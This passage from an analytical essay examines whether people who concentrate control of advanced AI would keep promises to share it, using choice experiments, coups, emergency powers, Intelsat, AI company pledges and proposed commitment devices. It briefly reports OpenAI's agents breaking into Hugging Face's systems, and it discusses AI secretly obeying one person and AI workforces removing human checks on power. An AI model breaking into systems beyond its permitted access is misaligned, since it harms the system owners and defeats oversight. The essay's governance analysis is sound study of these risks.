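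Wilkinson's other exceptions matter less here. One is that a risk-averse person prefers the safer of two options with equal expected value, however many other independent risks they face. In the main example, the options are equal when the planner gives their own rule an even chance of going well. Below even odds, handing over has higher expected utility, so the planner needs neither caution nor resolve to choose it. Another is that if planners drop resolve, caution has its full effect on their last decisions, when no further risks remain to offset them. That doesn't help with the handover, because at the later choice even the cautious planner in the main example prefers to keep power.

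## Experiments on whether people keep their plans

A resolute planner hands over power as planned, even though by then they would rather keep it. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people stick to their plans in this way with small sums of money, by asking them for a plan and comparing it with what they later choose. The results also bear on which condition people give up when they depart from expected utility, and on whether they foresee changing their minds.

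### Planning to gamble, then playing safe

*Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees* (Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments with 208 students at Purdue and Indiana universities. On each trial, a student could take 4 cents and stop, or pay 1 cent to try to move up a decision tree. A student who kept paying had about an even chance of reaching the top, and otherwise got nothing. In the first four experiments, students who reached the top chose between a sure 50 cents and a gamble with an even chance of winning $1.20 or having to do between 10 and 50 sums. In the last experiment, the sure amount was between $7 and $11, and the gamble paid an unknown amount more or less than that.

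Students faced the choice at the top of the decision tree in three ways: as a plan made at the bottom, as a final choice made on reaching the top, and as a separate choice without a tree.

| Chose the gamble | As a plan | On reaching the top | On its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue, sure 50 cents | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Indiana, sure 50 cents | 56% | 48% | 43% |
| Indiana, sure $7 to $11 | 61% | 50% | 44% |

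Separability requires the last two columns to agree, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. Dynamic consistency requires plans to match final choices, but the plans differed from the choices in the other two columns, taken together, by more than chance would explain. So as a group, these students satisfied separability but violated dynamic consistency.

The effect is smaller than it looks, because people often answer the same question differently on two occasions. When students planned for the same decision twice, on separate trials, their plans differed 23% to 31% of the time. Their plans differed from the matching final choices 31% to 45% of the time. Overall, plans differed from final choices only about 8 percentage points more often than they differed from repeated plans. When the plan and the final choice came on the same trial, the gap was 5 points, probably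 because students remembered what they had planned.

Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found a similar pattern in 1998, with prizes of up to about $40. Busemeyer and colleagues report that 57% of the 51 people who planned in advance picked the gamble, compared with 38% of the 50 who faced it on its own. Because each person made only one choice, nobody could feel pressure to repeat an earlier answer, but the experiment also can't show any one person changing their mind.

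The Indiana students behaved like Ines, who plans to gamble for five million dollars and then takes the sure million. Busemeyer and colleagues think people pay more attention to the bad side of a gamble as it gets closer. Impatience can't explain the result with the larger sums, because the researchers paid all of that money at the end of the session. But some risk functions would produce the same reversal without a change in attention, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

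The matching reversal in a handover would be a planner who takes control intending to keep it and later prefers the safety of sharing it. In the main risk-weighted example, the planner instead intends to share control and later prefers to keep it. That example also requires a middling outcome for a planner who never reaches the later choice, whereas a student in the experiment who never reached the top got nothing.

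### Planning to stop, then chasing losses

Traders change their minds in the more worrying direction. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) studied 187,521 customers of an online brokerage between 2013 and 2015. Most of the customers' trades were bets on exchange rates with borrowed money. When opening a position, each trader had to set a loss and a gain at which the brokerage would automatically close it. Of these traders, 46% most often planned to stop after a smaller loss than gain, while 32% most often planned the opposite.

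The traders then did the reverse of what they had planned. When they were losing, they most often moved the loss limit further away, and when they were winning, they most often closed the position by hand before it reached the gain limit. On the median position, counting the borrowed money, the gain limit was at first 3.94 percentage points larger than the loss limit. By the time traders closed their positions, the loss limit was 5.46 points larger than the gain limit.

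Some positions lasted much longer, but half lasted less than four hours, which left little time for real news to justify changing them. Still, traders knew from the start that they could move their limits, and some may never have taken them seriously. The researchers therefore ran an online experiment in which 295 people could bet on tosses of a fair coin at 50 cents each. One group could make up to 26 tosses and decided after each whether to continue. Another group first set a total gain and a total loss at which they would have to stop. The rest could take only one toss.

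Among those who set limits and played, 84% planned to stop sooner when losing. On average, they set limits of a $7.99 gain and a $4.20 loss. But people deciding toss by toss were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first toss than after winning it. The comparison is between two different groups of people, but it is cleaner than the brokerage data because everyone knew the odds and the limits were binding.

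Two tosses are enough to explain the reversal. Someone who plans to bet again only if they win the first toss has a 1/4 chance of winning $1, a 1/4 chance of breaking even and a 1/2 chance of losing 50 cents. This plan appeals to people who give extra weight to small chances of large gains. After a win, however, the chance of ending with $1 rises to 1/2, which is no longer small enough to get extra weight, so they prefer to keep the 50 cents they have won. After a loss, they want to bet again to get back to where they started.

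This explanation comes from Kahneman and Tversky's cumulative prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point. Buchak's theory has no such starting point, and Heimer and colleagues argue that weighting probabilities can't produce the pattern without one. A person with r(p) = p² who valued every dollar equally would never have tossed the coin, because every plan in this game has an average payoff of zero. So the data are good evidence that people abandon plans about risk, but they don't support the mechanism behind the risk-weighted handover.

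These findings may be more relevant to a different promise, a group's promise to give up power if its rule goes badly, which is a plan to stop after losses. If the group's members behaved like these traders, they would respond to early failures by holding on to power in the hope of recovering.

Heimer and colleagues treat the plans as a better guide to what people want than their later choices. In another experiment, they let 160 people play one toss and then asked each of them the most they were willing to win or lose in total. Like the planners, these people chose to stop sooner when losing. This suggests that the loss-chasing depends partly on how the decision is presented, although a different question might have supported the later choices. It also doesn't follow that people ought to carry out their plans.

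### Thinking through one case at a time

Some of the trouble may come from planning itself, which requires people to imagine situations that haven't happened. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, tested whether people choose differently when the wording of a problem makes them imagine such situations.

In the study, 1,164 people were given problems of five kinds: Ellsberg's urn, two problems of the Allais type, an auction and an election. In each problem, the person's choice affects the payoff only in some states. One wording presented the problem in the usual way, and the other asked people to suppose that one of the states where their choice mattered had occurred, and told them what they would get otherwise. With the urn, for instance, people chose between the bets while supposing that the ball was not the colour on which both bets pay the same.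 They hadn't learnt anything about the ball, so the payoffs and the information were the same under both wordings.

Depending on the problem, between 20% and 70% of people chose differently under the two wordings. The new wording halved the number of choices that broke the standard rules in every problem except the one like Allais's original, where about as many people started breaking the sure-thing principle as stopped. So a good part of what looks like ambiguity aversion may be a failure to think through the cases, while the usual Allais choices are harder to explain this way. For the urn and the election, simply pointing out where the choice mattered made no significant difference, so people seem to need to imagine themselves in the situation.

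Everyone in this study chose before any uncertainty was resolved, so it doesn't show whether people keep their plans. It does suggest that planners could make better plans by imagining that it is 2035 and they still hold control, then asking what they would do. Those who answer that they would keep power would learn of this problem with their plan before taking control.

### Unknown odds

Researchers can use bets with unknown odds to check which condition ambiguity-averse people give up. In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) gave 90 people in Mannheim bets worth €4 each on an urn with 10 yellow balls and 20 that were blue or green in unknown proportion. Participants made the two usual Ellsberg choices, then made them again for the case where the ball was not green. The researchers dropped six people who had no preference and classed 46 of the remaining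 84 as ambiguity-averse.

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) gave 157 people in Rotterdam real information between choices. They first used bets on an ordinary three-colour bag to identify who was ambiguity-averse. A second bag held 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards. Each hundred had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, in the same unknown proportion. People picked one winning colour for odd cards and one for even cards, and won €10 if the card drawn matched their pick. Picking blue for odd and yellow for even gives 67 winning cards out of 200, because the blue cards in one hundred and the yellow cards in the other always add up to 67. Picking red for both gives 66.

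They then learnt whether the card was odd or even, and chose again. Learning this removed the protection that came from combining blue with yellow, much as a planner who learns that power won't disperse is left relying on the assembly alone. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse people who had combined the two colours, 17 switched to red and 4 kept to their plan.

| | Dominiak and colleagues | Bleichrodt and colleagues |
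|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity-averse people | 46 of 84 | 51 of 157 |
| Of these, broke dynamic consistency | 87% | 47% |
| Of these, broke separability | 24% | 26% |

Both groups of researchers conclude that ambiguity-averse people give up dynamic consistency more readily than separability. Differences in design explain much of the gap between 87% and 47%. In Mannheim, nobody could make the ambiguity-averse choices and satisfy both conditions. In Rotterdam, people could do so by picking red throughout, which meant giving up one winning card in 200, and 18 of the 51 did. Among the other 33, 73% broke dynamic consistency. The Rotterdam experiment also made the bets with unknown odds worth about 5 cents more on average, which may be why it found fewer ambiguity-averse people.

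Each design has a weakness. The Mannheim participants filled in all their answers before anyone drew a ball, so their later choices were about an imagined situation. Random answers would also have satisfied separability half the time but dynamic consistency only a quarter of the time. Dominiak and colleagues checked for this and found that people who were not neutral about unknown odds satisfied separability more often than chance (79%) and dynamic consistency less often (12%). Bleichrodt and colleagues tested separability by comparing choices about two different bags, which works only if people thought of the bags as alike.

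### Whether people see the change coming

The Rotterdam participants did not know that they would choose again, so they could not plan for a change of mind. Georgalos (2020), in *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity*, told people in advance that they would choose twice. In each of 60 questions, 58 participants divided tokens among three colours of ball, which tumbled in a transparent container too fast to count. They then learned that one colour had been ruled out, lost their tokens on it and could redistribute the rest. A person who foresees how they will redistribute may divide the tokens differently at the start.

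Georgalos fitted a statistical model of each type of chooser to each person's answers. About half the participants matched expected utility. Most of the others matched the sophisticated type, a few the naive type and very few the resolute type. These labels depend on the formulas he used for each type's preferences. The news was also hypothetical, and participants were paid for only one question, at the end.

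People showed less foresight in the coin-toss experiment. Those who could bind themselves to their limits were 13 percentage points more likely to start playing than those who decided toss by toss, so some of them apparently expected to stray from their plans. But in a further experiment with 149 people, just as many played when they could override their limits as when the limits were binding. Of those who reached a limit they could override, 80.7% went on to take more risk. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". Georgalos's participants answered the same kind of two-step question 60 times and may have learned to look ahead, whereas the coin-tossers set their limits only once.

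Few people in these experiments showed signs of resolve. Someone who carries out a plan may simply still like it, so the best evidence of resolve comes from people who keep to a plan but choose differently when given the same choice on its own. In Mannheim, 6 of the 46 ambiguity-averse people did this, as did 4 of the 22 people in Rotterdam who had combined blue with yellow. These numbers are small, and nobody had told the participants that keeping to a plan might matter.

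### From small bets to a handover

The students at Purdue and Indiana earned about $8 each, and the participants in Rotterdam about €10. Raising the stakes from cents to dollars made little difference in the decision-tree experiments, but that is almost no evidence about how people would act with control of advanced AI at stake. Having some money at stake may make naive behaviour less common. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, an experiment that sorted people into similar types, naive behaviour was slightly more common when the choices were hypothetical.

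The delays were also short. In the decision-tree experiments, people made their plans and choices within a session of about an hour and a half, and the average position at the brokerage lasted three and a half days. Over five years, people could forget why they made a plan, but they could also write it down and have others remind them of it.

The largest difference is that everyone in these studies chose alone, mostly with their own payoff at stake. No participant had promised anyone anything or held power over people who would lose if the participant changed their mind. A promise might make people more likely to keep a plan, and power might make them less likely to, but these experiments can't show which effect is stronger. Historical handovers of power did involve promises and high stakes, but the person who had to give up power was not always the one who had made the plan.

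## When someone else makes the later choice

The planner who designs a handover in 2030 may not be the person who has to carry it out in 2035. Planners die, retire and lose elections. Some are advisers who never hold power themselves and draw up a plan for a president or a company to follow. People also compete for power, so whoever ends up with it may want it more than the planner did. That person can refuse to share it even if the planner never changes their mind.

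### Consistent people and a broken promise

Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. Someone would benefit if others believed their promise, but everyone can see that the person will have no reason to keep it when the time comes.

The problem can arise even when everyone is consistent. Suppose a planner and a future holder of power both maximise expected utility. They agree that if the holder keeps power, there is a 0.4 chance of a near-best future (worth 100) and a 0.6 chance of lasting bad rule (worth 0). Shared control is still worth 50, never concentrating control is worth 48, and there is still a 0.3 chance that the later choice arises. The holder cares about humanity as much as the planner does, but gets an extra 25 units from staying in charge.

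| | Planner, at the start | Holder, at the start | Holder, when the later choice comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never concentrate | 48 | 48 | does not arise |
| Concentrate, then hand over | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Concentrate, then keep power if possible | 47 | 54.5 | 65 |

The planner prefers the handover at the start and would still prefer it at the later choice, by 50 to 40. The holder prefers to keep power throughout. A planner who knows this will not concentrate control, so each gets 48 instead of the 50 that a handover would have given them. The holder would therefore gain from being able to make a binding promise to hand over power.

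Nobody in this example violates independence or the sure-thing principle, so a planner who gets rid of their own risk and ambiguity aversion still has the problem. Resolute choice doesn't solve it either, because resolute choice means carrying out one's own plan, and the person holding power always planned to keep it.

### Why the promise is hard to enforce

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used a commitment problem to explain the spread of voting rights in nineteenth-century Europe. An elite that fears a revolution can promise to share its wealth. But the poor can organise a revolution only at certain times, and once the danger has passed, the elite would rather keep its money. The poor know this, so the promise may not satisfy them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the elite extends the vote instead, which gives the poor a say over taxes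 even after the threat has gone.

People waiting for a handover also have the most leverage before control is concentrated, when the group still needs money, staff and legal permission. Suppose being overthrown would reduce the payoff of the holder in the example by 50 units. Refusing to hand over is then worth 65 minus 50 times the chance of an overthrow, so the holder shares power only if that chance is above 30%. If the chance is 50% in 2030, the promise looks safe then, but if it has fallen to 10% by 2035, refusing is worth 60 and the holder refuses.

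Advanced AI could cause such a fall. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours points out that anyone running a project that size has to persuade its staff that the work is at least acceptable. A workforce of AI systems would remove this check. Governments also have a financial reason to look after their citizens, who work more productively and pay more tax when they are healthy and contented. If AI companies supplied most government revenue, that reason would largely disappear. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk of a similar loss of leverage.

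Doubts about a promise can cause harm before anyone breaks it. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a state which expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. A rival may therefore attack while it still can, even though a lasting peaceful deal would leave both better off. A country that doubts the group will hand over control as promised has the same reason to sabotage the group's AI project early.

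### How reliable the holder must be

The cautious planner in the main example, who has r(p) = p², had to be about 57% sure that they would hand over power themselves before taking control was worthwhile. The same calculation applies when someone else holds power.

Let h be the chance that the holder honours the handover if the choice arises. The overall chance of a broken promise is then b = 0.3 × (1 − h). If a holder who breaks the promise has a 0.8 chance of bringing a near-best future, concentrating control is worth

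50 × r(1 − 0.2b) + 50 × r(0.8b) = 50 − 20b + 34b².

This exceeds 48, the value of never concentrating, if b is below about 0.128. (It also exceeds 48 if b is above 0.46, but b can't be more than 0.3.) So 1 − h must be below 0.128/0.3, or about 0.43, and h must be at least about 57%.

The figure of 0.8 came from the planner's view of their own rule. Someone who has just broken a promise to share power may be a worse bet. If that person has only an even chance of ruling well, concentrating control is worth

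50 × r(1 − 0.5b) + 50 × r(0.5b) = 50 − 50b + 25b².

Now b must be below about 0.041, so h must be at least about 86%. The next table gives the minimum h for other values and for a planner who maximises expected utility.

| Chance that a holder who breaks the promise rules well | Minimum h, planner with r(p) = p² | Minimum h, expected-utility maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 57% | none |
| 0.5 | 86% | none |
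| 0.4 | 89% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 78% |
| 0 | 93% | 87% |

An expected-utility maximiser has no minimum in the first two rows because they think a broken promise would do no harm on average. If they expect the promise-breaker to rule badly, they too need a reliable holder.

The minimum also rises when the alternative improves. If never concentrating control is worth 49 instead of 48, the first figure in the table rises from 57% to about 82%. The minimum is also higher if nobody else is likely to interrupt the holder's control. If the holder has an even chance of ruling well and the planner is certain that the later choice will arise, the holder must be at least 96% reliable.

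Giving power to someone else can also improve a plan. In the main example, the planner would certainly keep power, so a sophisticated planner declines to take it. The same planner would accept the plan if power went instead to someone who was 60% likely to hand it over and would rule as well as the planner if they kept it.

### Coups that promised elections

Soldiers who overthrow a government often promise to hold elections and leave, so coups provide promised handovers that one can count. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) calls coups with such promises "promissory coups". Its supplemental material (Bermeo, 2016) lists coups in countries that a standard index rated as democracies, and sorts them by whether the first formal statement promised elections and a return to democracy. A third of the statements before 1989 made this promise, compared with 11 of 13 afterwards.

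The article follows 12 coups from 1990 to 2012 that it treats as promissory, though the list does not count one of them, in Fiji in 2000, as promissory. How often the leaders kept their word depends on how the promise is interpreted.

| Test of the promise | Coups that passed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| An election took place under the coup makers | 11 |
| Opponents of the coup won an election | 5 |
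| Political and civil rights improved substantially | 1 |

Haiti was the exception on the first test. Its elected president returned only after an international intervention. Elsewhere the wait ranged from five months in Honduras to more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji. Lesotho was the only country where rights improved substantially.

These counts give estimates of 92%, 42% and 8% for h. The middle test is too strict, because a leader who wins a fair election has still let voters choose. But several of the winners had years to shape the contest first. Frank Bainimarama ruled Fiji by decree for over seven years before he won 59% of the vote. Even losing an election didn't always keep the military out of power. Thailand's generals let their opponents win in 2007, but the military seized power again in 2014 without promising elections.

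Marinov and Goemans (2014) are more hopeful than Bermeo. In *Coups and Democracy*, they found that the great majority of successful coups before 1991 led to durable rule by the new leaders, whereas most later ones were followed by competitive elections. An earlier draft, *Electoral Reversals*, used data up to 2001 and found that 74% of successful coups after 1990 were followed by such elections within five years. Their results differ from Bermeo's partly because they also count coups against dictators, after which any competitive election is a gain.

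A rate of 74% would satisfy the planner who needs 57% but not the one who needs 86%. But the rate doesn't apply directly to either planner, because the leaders had a strong outside reason to hold elections. According to *A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014), a summary of the research, that reason was foreign aid. The European Union, and later the United States, expected new regimes to hold elections quickly and withheld aid if they did not. After the Soviet Union collapsed, poor countries had no other large donor. The countries that depended most on Western aid were the first to hold competitive elections after their coups.

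Aid also affected who launched coups. A plotter whose policies most voters would reject has little to gain from a coup that must end in an election, so they may never attempt one. The leaders in the later data are therefore disproportionately people who expected elections to suit them. Someone who gained power without this selection would probably be less reliable. Donors would also have little influence over a group with advanced AI, because the group could produce what it needed without them.

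*The Broken Promise*, a book chapter on coups that began with promises of democracy and ended in dictatorship, describes two ways leaders came to break those promises. Some got carried away by their victory, while others calculated that a loyal dictator would serve the military better than voters would. The second group could break its promise without any change in values or unusual attitude to risk.

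### States of emergency

Emergency powers resemble temporary concentration more closely than coups do, because a government usually takes them under a constitution that allows it. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first edition of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59% for the same number of countries over the same years, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the method of analysis.

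Neither figure is the chance that a government will keep its emergency powers. Suppose, for illustration, that democracy eroded in 4% of ordinary years. A 75% increase would mean that it eroded in 7% of emergency years and did not erode in the other 93%.

It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the emergency itself. Countries declare emergencies when they are already in trouble, and leaders who want to dismantle democracy have more reason to declare one. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of a serious illness and may also make the illness worse. A planner who took power reluctantly, in a healthy democracy, might therefore do better than these countries. But outsiders would have trouble telling that planner from a leader who wanted an excuse to take power.

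Most governments seem to respect the formal rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* covers 853 declarations and identifies 115 (13%) as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely to break the constitution. The remaining 87% can't be used to estimate h, because a lawful emergency can still do lasting harm. Also, in an ordinary emergency, judges, officials and soldiers stay in their jobs and can refuse an order. If AI did much of their work, the holder would need fewer people to agree.

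### Intelsat

In a more encouraging case, from satellite communications, someone else did make the later choice. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a number of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and manage a global satellite system. Under the interim agreements, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. COMSAT, a company the US government had established for the purpose, managed the system.

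In return, the United States accepted that fourteen kinds of important decision would require another 12.5% of the votes on top of its own share, so it needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock, and Canada, Japan and Australia could supply that between them. The United States also had to convene negotiations for permanent agreements, in which every member would have a say.

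The United States convened the talks in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat over a transition that lasted until 1979. The United States had made the promise under Lyndon Johnson and gave up its majority under Richard Nixon.

The United States did this partly out of self-interest. In 1964, when it still had a near-monopoly on the technology, its negotiators wanted the interim terms to last as long as possible. But all sides expected that lead to shrink, so the allies' bargaining position would improve with time, unlike that of the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's account. The system also needed ground stations and radio frequencies that other countries had to approve, and the United States wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. The decisions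 it cared about most came early, and by 1973 it had the type of satellite it wanted and less use for a majority.

Intelsat shows that a dominant power can accept a temporary majority and later give it up. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because Forethought picked a single case that looked like a promising model. There may be many interim arrangements that nobody ever replaced.

Whether the same reasons would apply to AI depends mainly on whose position improves while everyone waits. The United States relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them, which gives its allies more leverage than they had over satellites. But the United States could develop a domestic chip industry, or acquire enough chips before the handover is due. Forethought notes that if American dominance grows over time, the United States may be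 less willing to trade later influence for early control. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments after one of them gained a decisive advantage.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* considers an even harder case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. It recommends placing that project under an explicitly interim arrangement. But a project that powerful would no longer need anyone else's ground stations, chips or goodwill, so it would lack the practical reasons the United States had for giving up its majority in Intelsat.

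### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have made public promises about their own conduct, and one of the best-known has changed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version, in force from 24 February 2026, under which it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

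Semafor covered the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The exception for close competition suggests why the company worried about slowing down. If rivals continue, a company that stops alone loses ground and may not make the world much safer. The new policy relies more on Risk Reports and on published safety plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

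Transformer, a publication about AI, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). One criticism is that companies are most tempted to neglect safeguards when competition is close, so the new policy drops the pause in the situation where outsiders would most want it. Anthropic also had strong competitors when it first published the policy in 2023, so it is hard to call competition unforeseen. In the company's defence, it may have learnt since that others would not make or keep similar pledges, and it announced the change instead of quietly ignoring the old policy.

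This promise was about safety, not sharing power, and the same company made and withdrew it. It resembles a promise to hand over power because nobody outside Anthropic could enforce it. Employees could resign and customers could leave, but the company decided when the promise stopped applying. A single reversal is weak evidence of how often AI companies keep promises, especially as kept promises attract less attention. Still, Anthropic withdrew the promise while it faced rivals, critics and governments, and whoever holds power in a temporary concentration might face none of them.

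### Whether secure power makes holders more generous

Most of the leaders in these cases were insecure. A coup leader who gives up power may go to prison, and a company that slows down may lose its business. Optimists expect a ruler with nothing to fear to behave better. If they are right, the historical record is too pessimistic a guide to how a secure ruler would act.

In the discussion of *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, the defender of this view argues that the ruler would not have to become a better person, because ordinary goodwill would be enough. The defender thinks malevolent people probably make up less than 1% of humanity, but concedes that they are over-represented in positions of power.

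One commenter replies that people often improve morally because something in their lives is difficult or painful, so a ruler who could have any pleasure on request might never make the effort. The commenter compares such a ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for. Another points out that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might control the culture in order to be admired. The defender answers that treating people well is the easiest way to win their admiration. That may be true of a ruler who is willing to hear what people really think, but a ruler who can shape opinion directly can win admiration more easily that way.

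If the optimists are right, the handover is less necessary, but that gives no reason to expect it. In the main example, the cautious planner will accept a holder who is certain to keep power if that holder has at least about an 83% chance of ruling well. The example originally put that chance at 80%, so a slightly more generous holder would be enough, though the people who were promised a share of control would still not get one.

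Sharing power also differs from sharing wealth, because even a ruler who could enrich everyone at little cost can't share control without losing some of it. And the security that is supposed to make the ruler kind depends on staying in power. General Salou Djibo, who took over Niger in a 2010 coup, held elections as required, but according to Goemans he first obtained immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. A ruler who is safe only in office has a similar reason to worry about leaving it.

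## Binding the holder of power to the handover

The sophisticated planner declines to take control because they expect they would keep it, and a planner who gives the job to someone else may expect that person would too. Either planner could go ahead if something reliably stopped the holder from keeping power. A binding device is anything that makes it impossible to break the plan later, or penalises breaking it.

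### The price of binding and of escape

Suppose that in the main risk-weighted example, a device guarantees the handover but lowers the value of every outcome by c units. This lowers the option's REU by the same amount, so taking control with the device has an REU of 50 − c. Declining control has an REU of 48, so the planner would use the device only if c is less than 2.

At the later choice, keeping power is worth 64 to the holder and handing it over is worth 50. If breaking out of the commitment device reduces the holder's payoff by e units whatever happens next, escaping is worth 64 − e. The holder escapes if this is more than 50, which is true whenever e is less than 14.

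A device therefore has to be easy to set up and hard to defeat. This is possible because a larger penalty need not be harder to create. Passing a law with a heavy penalty takes about as much effort as passing one with a light penalty, and a holder who complies never incurs either. But the holder will look for the easiest way to escape the penalty, so even a heavy one is useless if they can easily replace the official who imposes it.

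A penalty can work even if it is uncertain. The cautious holder hands over if keeping power carries more than about a 32% chance of an independent penalty of 30 units. Someone who maximises expected utility values keeping power at 80, so even a certain penalty of 30 would only make them indifferent. A device designed for a cautious holder may therefore fail if a less cautious one replaces them.

The device may also fail. If it is free, it must hold at least 57% of the time when the choice arises, the same reliability the planner needed from a human holder. That minimum rises to 82% if the device costs 1 unit and 91% if it costs 1.5 units.

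The ambiguity-averse planner is easier to bind. They would give up as much as 16.7 units at the start to make the handover irrevocable, but only 6.7 units (40 − 33.3) to escape it after learning that power won't disperse. Since a planner can't be sure which example they resemble, or who will hold power by then, it is safer to design the commitment to withstand a determined attempt to escape it.

### Planners who maximise expected utility

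A planner who maximises expected utility has no later change of preference to guard against, and in the main example a device binding them to the handover would leave them 9 units worse off. They may still accept one if other people can block the concentration of power. Taking control with the device gives them 50 units and being blocked gives them 48, so they would give up to 2 units to be believed.

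A planner may also want to bind someone else. In the example with a separate holder who enjoys being in charge, a reliable commitment device raises the planner's value for concentration from 47 to 50, and both people would welcome it at the start. At the later choice, however, the holder would give up as much as 15 units to escape it. Bar-Ilan University's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* describes a similar difficulty with climate change, asteroid impacts and AI safety, which all need continuous effort from later governments that today's government does not control.

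The blog post *Law-Following AI 3* gives an example of two leading AGI companies that would both gain from agreeing to common safety measures and sharing the profits. But they probably make no deal, because company X worries that company Y's AI will secretly earn money and send it straight to Y's shareholders, where X can't reach it, or will corrupt the courts if X sues.

### What the devices do

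| Device | Effect on the option of keeping power | Who could undo it | When it must be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date with required renewal | Removes the legal right to continue | Anyone who can change the law or ignore the courts | Before the holder can do either |
| Control split among several parties | Removes the ability to act alone | Enough of the parties acting together | Before one party can run the AI alone |
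| Outside auditors | Raise the chance that others notice and penalise a refusal | Whoever grants them access | While developers are still building the AI |
| Gradual handover | Reduces the gain from refusing as power moves | The holder, while they have most of the power | From the first day |
| AI that follows a charter | Removes the workforce for an unlawful refusal | Anyone who can retrain the AI or amend the charter | Before AI replaces soldiers and officials |

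### Expiry dates and renewal

An expiry date is most useful when the holder of power needs a new vote to keep it, because disagreement then ends the concentration. Under Musk's 2017 proposal for OpenAI, any two directors could block a change to the board, so disagreement would have preserved his position. If his extra seats had lapsed after two years unless all but one of the directors voted to renew them, any two directors could have ended them by refusing.

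The people waiting for power could also have the right to decide when to take it. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* surveys legal tools for agreements that people make before advanced AI and must keep afterwards. One is the option contract, in which someone might pay $100 for the right to buy a piece of land for $5,000 at any time in the next thirty days. The seller cannot withdraw the offer during that time. An assembly could have the same kind of right to take control at any time after 1 January 2035. It could wait if it wasn't ready, and the holder of power would have no say in the timing.

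Courts can enforce such terms as long as officials obey court orders. The usual remedy for a broken contract is money, which would hardly deter someone whose AI can produce great wealth. Treaties offer less protection. *Law-Following AI 3* mentions Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for security assurances that Russia later violated.

A technical lock, such as one that stops the AI system from running unless the assembly renews its authorisation each year, would not depend on courts. But it would have to withstand a holder with five years to remove it and a very capable AI to help, and it would be useless if the holder had an unlocked copy.

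### Several parties in control

If running, copying or retraining the AI requires approval from several parties, none of them can keep power alone, but they can still agree to keep it. Five generals who share control, for example, may all prefer ruling to holding elections. Some of the parties should therefore be people who gain from the handover, such as members of the future assembly.

The holder can also offer the other parties a share of the gains from keeping power. If any one party's approval is enough to cancel the handover, the holder needs to persuade only the most willing. Intelsat's voting rules were enforceable against the United States in practice because the other members also controlled things the satellite system needed. A voting rule for AI would depend on courts, as an expiry date would, unless each party physically controlled part of what the system needs to run.

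### Auditors and the promises of 2026

Auditors can discover a holder's preparations to keep power, such as AI systems that secretly obey one person. They do not stop the holder themselves, so somebody else has to impose a penalty.

Promises that AI companies made in September 2026 show how much outside scrutiny they will accept voluntarily. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. On 29 September, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

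Anthropic had made a start by 15 October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

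On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". They may publicly explain the limits of their work, but they may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. They must also involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with employees it hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

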